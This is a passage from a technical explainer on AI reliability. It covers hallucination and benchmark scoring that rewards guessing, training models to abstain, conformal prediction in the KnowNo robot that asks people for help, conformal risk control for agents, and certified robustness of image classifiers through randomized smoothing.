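These results don't show that every language model must hallucinate, as both papers state. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple counterexample, a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system is not calibrated. In ordinary text, people who write about a birthday usually give the date, so a model that imitates the text does too. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it lacks the date produces that phrase much more often than the text does. This makes its miscalibration large enough that the lower bound drops to zero or below.

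The calibration in the theorems means only that the model's output resembles its training text, so a model can lack it and still estimate correctly how likely its answers are to be right. Pretraining encourages this calibration, because when the model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low around the cut-off, rescaling them would reduce its loss. Later training stages have other goals. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

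Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, a model with no innovation never hallucinates, and a model with some innovation almost certainly does, whether or not it is calibrated. To avoid hallucinations, a model therefore has to repeat what it has seen or abstain, and more training data alone doesn't help as long as it keeps producing new statements.

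That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for lunches and birthdays but false for sums, where a learner can find the rule and apply it to new numbers. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts like these. There is also no such reason for facts that appear many times in training, such as the titles of published articles. Models have still invented article titles, so those errors must have other causes, perhaps limited capacity.

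### Scores that reward guessing

Even if hallucination isn't inevitable after pretraining, it persists, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

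They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, and at *t* = 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper misprints this as 2).

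Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized can change its behavior without training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, asked for a confidence estimate, and listed some principles of honesty. Without this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97 percent of the questions on PopQA, a test about obscure facts, and got 53.3 percent of those answers wrong. With it, the model answered 56.4 percent and got 35.5 percent of them wrong. For every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 52 to 20, while correct answers fell from 45 to 36. The model was still overconfident. Under these payoffs it should answer only when it is more than 70 percent likely to be right, but only 64.5 percent of its answers were correct.

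Zong and colleagues measured guessing directly by making the model give its best guess after each abstention. This showed which questions it would get wrong if it always answered, and what share of those it had answered instead of abstaining. For GPT-5 mini, that share was 95 percent without special instructions and 36 percent with the new prompt. A prompt that only asked it to say "I don't know" if uncertain lowered the share to 12 percent, but the model also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

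A guessing rate of this kind measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 50 wrongly and declines the other 50. Its guessing rate is 50 percent, because it answered half of the 100 questions it didn't know, but only about 5 percent of its answers are wrong. Another model answers 100 correctly, answers 90 wrongly and declines the other 810. Its guessing rate is just 10 percent, but nearly half of its answers are wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers therefore also needs to know how many it gets right.

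### Training models to abstain

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to reduce guessing in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. One was reinforcement learning with a reward like the score above, meant to teach the model when to abstain. It brought no consistent gains, though the training was brief and used only 504 questions.

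The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers to predict which were correct. The system showed an answer only if the predicted probability exceeded the required confidence, 65 percent in some tests and 85 percent in others. Terven and colleagues compared the selector with a filter based on the original model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. On the trivia test TriviaQA, switching from the filter to the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered the share of wrong answers among them from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. That is about 26 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 16, with no increase in wrong ones.

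On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains, because it lost more points on wrong answers than it gained on correct ones. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted the selector only on TriviaQA, so this is a failure under distribution shift. The threshold learner can't fail this way, because it abstains whenever the rules that fit its data disagree. Nobody can list all the rules that fit a language model's training data, so the selector has to rely on an estimated probability, which may be wrong for unfamiliar questions.

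Models may have better information about when to abstain than their answers reflect. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. They looked at each model's scores just before it produced its first word, and compared the score of the most likely word to begin an answer with that of the most likely word to begin an abstention. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance in every model, but the answer word still scored higher for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

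Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the model. Some, in the earlier layers, make the model more likely to answer. Others act later and make it more likely to abstain, but their effect is often too weak to reverse the outcome. A small network that takes the activity of these components as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than a method based on the models' own scores, and the improvement carried over to tests it hadn't been trained on.

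Neither the selector nor this network has a proven limit on its errors. Terven and colleagues note that conformal abstention can limit the probability of giving a wrong answer if the data are exchangeable. Related methods indicate uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers instead of one.

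## Conformal prediction in a robot that asks for help

A robot can use a set of possible answers to decide when to consult a person. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl to take, and the metal one could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that asks a person whenever more than one action remains plausible. Its planner was PaLM-2L, a Google language model that newer ones have since replaced, but the statistical method works with any model and researchers still build on it.

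KnowNo chooses each action in four stages:

1. The language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that action.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
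4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right one from the list, or stops the robot if it isn't there.

KnowNo's guarantee comes from setting the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a method that goes back to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders.

### Setting the threshold

The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure in four steps:

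1. **Score.** Choose a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that is higher the worse option *y* seems to fit input *x*. KnowNo's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in *y*.
2. **Calibration set.** Collect *n* tasks that the model didn't train on, label the right action in each, and compute that action's score.
3. **Threshold.** Choose a permitted failure rate α. Sort the *n* scores and let *q* be the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
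4. **Prediction set.** For a new input *x*, keep every option whose score is at most *q*:

$$C(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\le q\,\}$$

With 99 calibration tasks and α = 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest score. If *q* is 0.8, the set contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both are in the set and the robot asks for help. If there is only a plastic bowl and the model gives it 0.95, the robot goes ahead.

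### Why the set usually contains the right answer

The proof needs only exchangeability. Take the 99 calibration tasks and one new task, and compute the score of the right action in each. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Since every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the right action exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens exactly when its rank among all 100 is at most 90. Therefore

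$$\Pr[\,y_{\text{new}}\in C(x_{\text{new}})\,]=\frac{90}{100}$$

For other values of *n* and α, the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it. This probability is called the *coverage*.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If the confidences were random noise, the sets would still contain the right action 90 percent of the time, but they would also contain most of the wrong ones, and the robot would ask about almost everything. Unlike the cautious threshold learner, conformal prediction doesn't require the true rule to lie in a hypothesis class, but it allows errors at rate α.

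Very small error rates require many tasks here as well. The *k*-th smallest score exists only if *n* is at least 1/α − 1; with fewer tasks, the set has to contain every option. The minimum is nine tasks for α = 0.1 and almost a billion for α = 10⁻⁹.

The 90 percent is an average over new tasks and also over possible calibration sets. A company would normally calibrate once and keep the threshold, and its particular 99 tasks may have been unusually easy. If tasks are i.i.d., the coverage that results from one calibration set follows a known distribution, Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of

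$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{101}}\approx 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. About 6 percent of calibration sets give a coverage below 85 percent. With 1,000 tasks the standard deviation falls to about 1 point, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that number sufficient for most purposes.

Ren and colleagues set the threshold using 400 labelled tasks. Those tasks could be unrepresentative by chance, so to be 99 percent confident of at least 85 percent coverage, they had to aim for about 89 percent. Labelling 400 tasks took an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks.

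### A whole task as one data point

Many tasks take several steps, and the steps of one task aren't exchangeable. Each action changes the scene that the robot faces next, so the third step of a task doesn't resemble a random draw from all steps. KnowNo gets around this by treating the whole task as one data point. Its score is the worst score of any right action along the way:

$$s(\text{task})=\max_t\,\big(1-\text{confidence in the right action at step } t\big)$$

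If the model assigns confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 to the right actions, the task's score is 0.6. Calibration then works as before, using 99 or 400 whole tasks.

The robot can't compute this score before the task ends because it hasn't seen the later steps. But it can apply the same *q* at every step, because the largest of several numbers is at most *q* exactly when each of them is. With probability at least 1 − α, all of its sets during the task contain the right action, however many steps there are, without the need to add up a separate error rate for each step.

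The proof holds even though the calibration tasks only include scenes reached through correct actions, and a robot that has made a mistake may face different ones. As long as each set contains the right action, the robot either takes it or gets it from the person, so it keeps facing scenes like those in the calibration data. The first time a set omits the right action, the task already counts as a failure, so later steps don't matter.

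Whole-task calibration makes the robot ask for help more often. The right action has to pass the threshold at every step, including the one where the model is least confident, so *q* must be higher and the prediction sets larger.

### How often the robot succeeded and how often it asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in simulation, with vague instructions such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". In 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closer overall to the 85 percent target than five other methods did.

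They then ran two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the model's instructions. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled ambiguous requests, including the one about the bowl. The comparison method, Simple Set, ranks the options by confidence and adds them to the set until their total confidence passes a chosen level. The researchers tuned that level in simulation to match KnowNo's planning success.

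| Test | Method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | no guarantee | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | no guarantee | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | no guarantee | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | no guarantee | 62% | 51% | never |

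KnowNo met its target for plans in both tests, but in the kitchen it completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, so it doesn't cover failures such as a bowl slipping out of the gripper.

The robot asked for help at least once in 92 percent of the sorting trials. Many of those questions were unavoidable because the researchers had withheld preferences, but others came from the model's weaknesses. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the plan success rate stayed at 87 percent, but the help rate rose from 67 to 86 percent. The theory predicts this pattern for a worse model.

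Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of questions the robot asks while keeping the guarantee. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) guides the model to form plans that take its uncertainty into account. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to produce smaller prediction sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model list what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is, then judge the possible actions under each meaning.

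*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between making a good plan and completing the task. Its system, R2-VLA, controls a simulated robot arm with a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. A second, smaller network estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers run complete tasks with each candidate value and count the failures, whether the robot planned badly or dropped a bowl. A statistical test then rejects every candidate that might fail too often. For example, with 100 runs and a single candidate, 13 or fewer failures would show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 20 percent. The test has to be stricter when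 there are more candidates.

R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and got 78.9 percent instead of 80 in the other. The targets were modest, between 35 and 80 percent, and the robot asked for help at 14 to 66 percent of its decision points. With one of the models, R2-VLA had an average success rate of 72 percent, compared with 65.5 percent when the robot asked equally often but at random moments. The helper was another trained network, so the results don't show how well the system would work with people.

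### Average coverage and the single input

Suppose one task in ten involves the microwave. If the robot's sets always contain the right action for other tasks but never for microwave tasks, its coverage is the guaranteed 90 percent, even though it fails on every task that risks a fire. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar example with two groups of people.

Coverage of 90 percent at each single input would be much better. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. They consider predictions of a number, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, where the prediction set is a range. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, had proved that if inputs vary continuously, a method with this coverage for every possible distribution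 must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. The examples almost certainly don't include a patient with exactly the same measurements as the new one, so the method can't rule out that patients with those measurements respond differently. As in the no-free-lunch theorems, the data are informative about new inputs only under some assumption that connects those inputs to old ones.

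Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One way to meet it is to run ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5 percent. Even if all the misses, 0.5 percent of the population, fall within a group that makes up 10 percent, that group's miss rate is 5 percent. The ranges are then much wider than a patient or doctor would like, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for every distribution.

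Both results allow every conceivable group, including ones nobody would think of defining. Useful guarantees are possible if the collection of groups is simple, meaning that its VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples in the smallest group. The easiest case is a short list of groups fixed in advance. For example, engineers could calibrate the robot separately on microwave tasks to get 90 percent coverage for those tasks too. But they have to think of the dangerous group beforehand and collect enough examples of it.

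### From the right set to the right action

Even when the set contains the right action, someone has to choose it. Ren and colleagues assume that the person helping the robot always chooses correctly. If the robot asks for help on 67 percent of tasks and the person chooses wrongly one time in 20, the success rate can fall by about 3 percentage points. If the set contains both bowls, an agent working without supervision has no basis for choosing between them.

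Coverage also counts all misses equally, so putting an apple in the wrong bin is as bad as starting a fire. *Conformal risk control* replaces the yes-or-no question with a loss, a number between 0 and some maximum *B* that measures how bad the outcome is. A setting λ controls how cautious the system is. The method picks the least cautious λ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha$$

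where *L_i*(λ) is the loss on calibration task *i*, and *B* stands for the unknown loss on the next task. The expected loss on the next task is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, 99 tasks and α = 0.1 allow nine misses, which leads back to the 90th smallest score.

The proof assumes that the tasks are exchangeable and that more caution never increases the loss on any task. The loss from a fire can be set a thousand times higher than the loss from a misplaced apple, but the guarantee limits only the average loss, so a rare fire can occur without exceeding the limit.

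### When the tasks change

Suppose 80 percent of the calibration instructions are clear and 20 percent are vague, and the sets contain the right action for 98 percent of the clear ones and 58 percent of the vague ones. Overall coverage is then 90 percent. In a household where half of the instructions are vague, coverage falls to 78 percent, although the robot handles each kind as well as before. *Robust Validation* (2020) measured this effect on nine standard datasets by shifting the inputs along the direction in which they varied most. Even small shifts often pushed coverage below its target, sometimes far below.

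*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects for this shift by weighting each calibration task by how common such tasks are now relative to before. In the example, each vague instruction counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each clear one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and the threshold comes from the weighted scores. As *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains, the method assumes that only the inputs have changed and that the distribution of right answers for a given input has not. If the new household wants leftovers in the oven instead of the microwave, reweighting the old tasks doesn't help.

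The original version also requires exact weights. These are easy to get with two kinds of instruction but hard with camera images, because nobody can say how much more common a particular image has become. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) estimates only certain averages that depend on the likelihood ratio, rather than the full ratio.

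Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès took another approach in 2021 with *adaptive conformal inference*, which assumes nothing about how the data arise. The system adjusts its setting after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the rate used to build the set at time *t*, err_t is 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. After a miss, the next set gets larger, and after a success slightly smaller. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every option and can't miss; if it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses. So α_t never moves far outside that range, and adding up the updates shows that after *T* predictions the share of misses differs from α by at most

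$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

With α and α₁ at 0.1, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 predictions, the difference is at most 0.9 percentage points, even if an adversary chooses the data. This is a hard guarantee on the long-run error rate, but it doesn't ensure that the predictions are useful. A system that returned all options nine times in ten and none the tenth time would have the same error rate. The method also requires feedback after every prediction, and a robot that acts without asking may never be told if it takes the wrong bowl.

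### Sets and filters for language models

A prediction set is a short list when a robot has five options, but a question to a chatbot has countless possible answers, many of which mean the same thing, so researchers had to adapt the method. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed *conformal factuality*, which deletes doubtful claims from an answer. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the steps. Software splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence. A calibration answer's score is the highest confidence among its false claims, and the threshold is the usual *k*-th smallest score. The software then deletes every claim in a new answer whose confidence is at or below the threshold. With probability at least 1 − α, no false claims remain.

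An empty answer satisfies this guarantee too, so how useful the answers are depends on how well the confidences separate true claims from false ones. A claim counts as false here if the reference answer doesn't support it. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that looser tests of correctness can count incomplete or misleading answers as correct, which makes the guarantee less meaningful. It also describes conformal abstention, which can limit wrong answers to, say, 5 percent of all questions. A model that answers only one question in ten could then still get half of its answers wrong.

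Deleting a claim from a chain of reasoning can remove something a later step depends on. *Coherent factuality* removes claims while keeping the remaining argument intact, but according to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), it assumes that the true logical dependencies between claims are known, and often they aren't. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead changes how the model generates its answer, favouring answers whose claims all have high confidence. This method met the desired level of factuality and produced more useful answers than deletion did, especially where claims depended on one another.

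Someone reading a medical answer may care more about the share of remaining claims that are false. Ordinary conformal risk control can't limit this share, because stricter filtering sometimes raises it. If an answer contains two true claims and one false one, deleting a true claim raises the false share from a third to a half. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such losses. The extended method starts from the most cautious setting and relaxes it step by step, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the limit α. The expected loss can still exceed α by a small amount that depends on how smoothly the loss varies and how much one data point can change the chosen setting. On medical answers from GPT-3.5, the method kept the false share at or below every target tested and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

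### Agents that change their own data

A learning agent causes some of the shift itself. It improves its behaviour using past data, then encounters situations the old behaviour would rarely have produced. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formally describes this problem for algorithms that design proteins, where each round of experiments determines which molecules the algorithm proposes next.

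Prinster and colleagues use the fact that the agent's own choices are the one part of the shift it can calculate. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The agent starts with a safe policy whose risk is already within the limit α, and a newer policy, trained for better results, whose risk nobody has measured. It mixes them by capping how much more likely an action can become:

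$$\pi_\beta(a)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)\big)$$

Suppose the safe policy takes some action 1 percent of the time and the new policy takes it 30 percent of the time. If β is 5, the mixture gives that action a probability of 5 percent before rescaling. The agent then estimates the risk for each β from past data, weighting every past action by how much more often the mixture would take it. It increases β from near zero and stops before the estimate exceeds α.

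In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated biomolecular design task, and some of them were infeasible. Without the control method, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80 percent. The method held it near the chosen limit, α, and limits somewhat above 60 percent improved the results slightly, probably because fewer proposals were wasted. Such a high limit is acceptable when a failure only wastes one evaluation, but where failures do harm, α has to be low, and the agent may have to stay close to its safe policy.

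The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of situations the agent meets stays the same, and it limits the risk only on average. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* that the proof requires exact weights, which involve every possible ordering of the data. Twenty past actions and one new one have about 5 × 10¹⁹ orderings, so the practical version uses approximations that the proof doesn't cover. Guo and colleagues compute better approximations and aim to limit the risk with high probability instead of on average, but their guarantee is exact only as the amount of data grows without bound.

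A threshold calibrated under one robot controller isn't valid for the next. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) handles this by widening the safety margin to allow for how much an update to the controller can change the scores. Engineers need a proven limit on that change, which is plausible for a physical system with known equations but much harder to obtain for a language model.

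Agents built on language models face the same problem within a single task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the later steps of a run may not resemble the calibration data, and that recalibrating each prediction separately ignores the dependence between steps. Calibrating on whole tasks, as KnowNo does, avoids this but requires someone to label the right actions at every step, and a long programming task can have many good sequences of actions. Liu and colleagues need to know only whether each run succeeded, but they restart every calibration task from the same state for each candidate threshold, and repeat the calibration with fresh tasks whenever the robot adds new examples to its memory. This is feasible in a simulator, but an agent that sends e-mails or moves money can't undo its actions and start again.

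## Certified robustness of an image classifier

Conformal prediction relies on assumptions about where the data come from, so someone who can choose the inputs can make it fail. Image classifiers are a well-known target. An attacker can alter the pixels of a photograph that a network labels correctly so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network mislabels the altered copy. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples*.

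To measure the size of a change, treat a photograph as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour. If δ is the list of changes to these numbers, its length is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots}$$

An attacker limited to a change of length 0.5 can alter one number by half its range, or 1,000 numbers by about 4 of the 255 brightness levels each. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that a change of this size is often enough to bring a modern classifier's accuracy close to zero.

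### Why failed attacks prove little

Developers can include adversarial examples in the training data, and the network will then usually withstand the attacks they know. But other attacks may still succeed. A typical test image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and no search can try every way of changing them slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

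A proof of robustness would have to cover every change to the image up to some length. In 2019, methods that could check this exactly worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, too few to recognise realistic photographs. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by proving the robustness of a different classifier, which uses the network as a component.

### A vote over noisy copies

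Their method is called *randomized smoothing*. Let *f* be any image classifier. The *smoothed classifier* *g* adds random noise ε to the image *x* and returns the label that *f* is most likely to give:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[\,f(x+\varepsilon)=c\,],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each number, with standard deviation σ. Suppose *f* gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. Then *g* gives the same label to every image closer to *x* than

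$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard Gaussian variable has a 99 percent chance of being below 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

To see why this holds, suppose *f* labels a share *p* of the noisy copies "cat". These copies form a cloud centred on *x*, and an attacker who changes the image by δ, with length *r*, moves the whole cloud by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so *f* must still label part of the new one "cat". The theorem assumes nothing about *f* except *p*, so it must hold even for the worst *f* with that *p*.

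The worst *f* makes its errors where they will count most after the move. Those are the points farthest out in the direction of δ, which are rare in the old cloud and more common in the new one. So it says "cat" everywhere up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and something else beyond. For a share *p* of the old cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*. The attack moves the centre of the cloud *r* closer to the boundary, so the share of "cat" falls to

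$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is more than one half exactly when *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Cohen and colleagues also show that this is the largest radius anyone can guarantee without knowing more about *f*, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its vote beyond it.

### A statistical certificate for any image

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it by running *f* on many noisy copies. If 99,000 out of 100,000 copies get the label "cat", then with 99.9 percent confidence *p* is at least 0.989. The certified radius is then 1.15, instead of the 1.16 it would be if *p* were known to be 0.99.

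Sampling also limits how large the radius can get. Suppose all 100,000 copies agree. As with a system that has passed every test, this only limits how often exceptions can occur. With 99.9 percent confidence,

$$p\ \ge\ 0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx 0.99993$$

With σ = 0.5, this gives a certified radius of about 1.9, even for a classifier that labels every image "cat" and whose true radius is infinite. A million copies would raise the certified radius only to about 2.2.

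The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee, with up to a 0.1 percent chance that the radius is too large. That chance comes entirely from the noise the software adds, so the guarantee holds for any image, even one chosen by an adversary, provided the adversary can't predict or influence the noise.

This makes the certificate useful for images that someone may already have altered. If the software certifies "cat" with radius 1.15 for the image it received, then *g* would also have classified the original as "cat", as long as the attacker's change was shorter than 1.15.

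Everyday predictions also rely on sampling but need far fewer copies. With 100 copies, one of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can leave the vote nearly tied. The system then keeps abstaining even though *g*'s answer is the same.

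### Results on ImageNet

The standard measure is *certified accuracy* at a radius *r*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The usual large test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 percent certified accuracy on it at radius 0.5. They trained the network on noisy images because an ordinary network classifies such images poorly.

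Carlini and colleagues reached 71 percent in 2022 without training any new models. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise and is used in many image generators, then labelled the cleaned copy with an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because *f* can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

A diffusion model sometimes cleans a very noisy image into a picture of something else. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier mainly on cleaned images that still show the original object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) instead searches for noise that produces especially misleading cleaned images, and trains the classifier on those. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive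 Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network to clean and classify images in one step, which is much faster.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Tuning on recognisable images (2024) | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| Single network (January 2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
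| Tuning on misleading images (September 2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The 74 percent comes from only 100 test images and has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, while the 2022 and 2024 figures for denoisers come from 1,000 images each. So results have clearly improved at larger radii since 2022, but little at radius 0.5. In May 2026, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* still listed the 2022 denoiser ahead of its own, faster method on ImageNet.

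An older paper, *DensePure* (2022), reported 77.8 percent at radius 0.5, higher than any result in the table. Its method cleans each copy several times and takes a vote. When Lei and colleagues ran the method again, they got 64.6 percent. Their classifier was right on 81 percent of ordinary ImageNet images, while Carlini and colleagues put the original classifier at 89 percent. Certified accuracy evidently depends heavily on the underlying classifier's accuracy.

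It also depends on the noise level, σ. The figures in the table use the best σ for each radius, but anyone deploying a system has to pick one before knowing how large an attack will be. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that with σ = 0.5, the diffusion denoiser certified 64.4 percent of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2.0, because 10,000 agreeing copies can't certify a radius above about 1.6. With σ = 1, it certified 24 percent at radius 2.0, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 56 percent.

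Sun and colleagues' system chooses σ separately for each image. An attacker might then try to change the choice of σ instead of the label, so a second smoothed network makes that choice, which is also certified. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The two failure probabilities add up, so each certificate gets half of the permitted 0.1 percent. A single system of this kind reached a certified accuracy of 60.6 percent at radius 0.5, 48 percent at 1.0 and 17 percent at 2.0, using about 60 percent more computation than ordinary smoothing. The proofs are machine-checked.

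### The cost per image

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Lei and colleagues timed later methods on a single data-centre GPU. With 10,000 noisy copies, the diffusion denoiser took almost 4 minutes per image, and the most accurate version of DensePure took 52 minutes. A smaller version of Lei and colleagues' own network took 6 seconds and certified 62.6 percent of images at radius 0.5. The larger version in the table took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies.

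All of these times are too long for a car that has to react to a road sign. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The method approximates most of the network near the image by a linear function, estimates how its outputs would vary under noise, and samples from that estimate instead of running the network thousands of times. The confidence bound covers sampling error but not approximation error, so if the approximation is poor for some image, the certificate can be wrong more often than the stated confidence level suggests.

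Another approach avoids sampling by designing the network so that its outputs can't change faster than its input. The gap between the top two scores then gives a radius within which the label won't change. This is a hard guarantee, with no probability of error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with up to 2 billion parameters. But one of them has a certified accuracy of only 22.4 percent at radius 1.0, and it classifies only 41 percent of unaltered images correctly.

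### Stable but wrong

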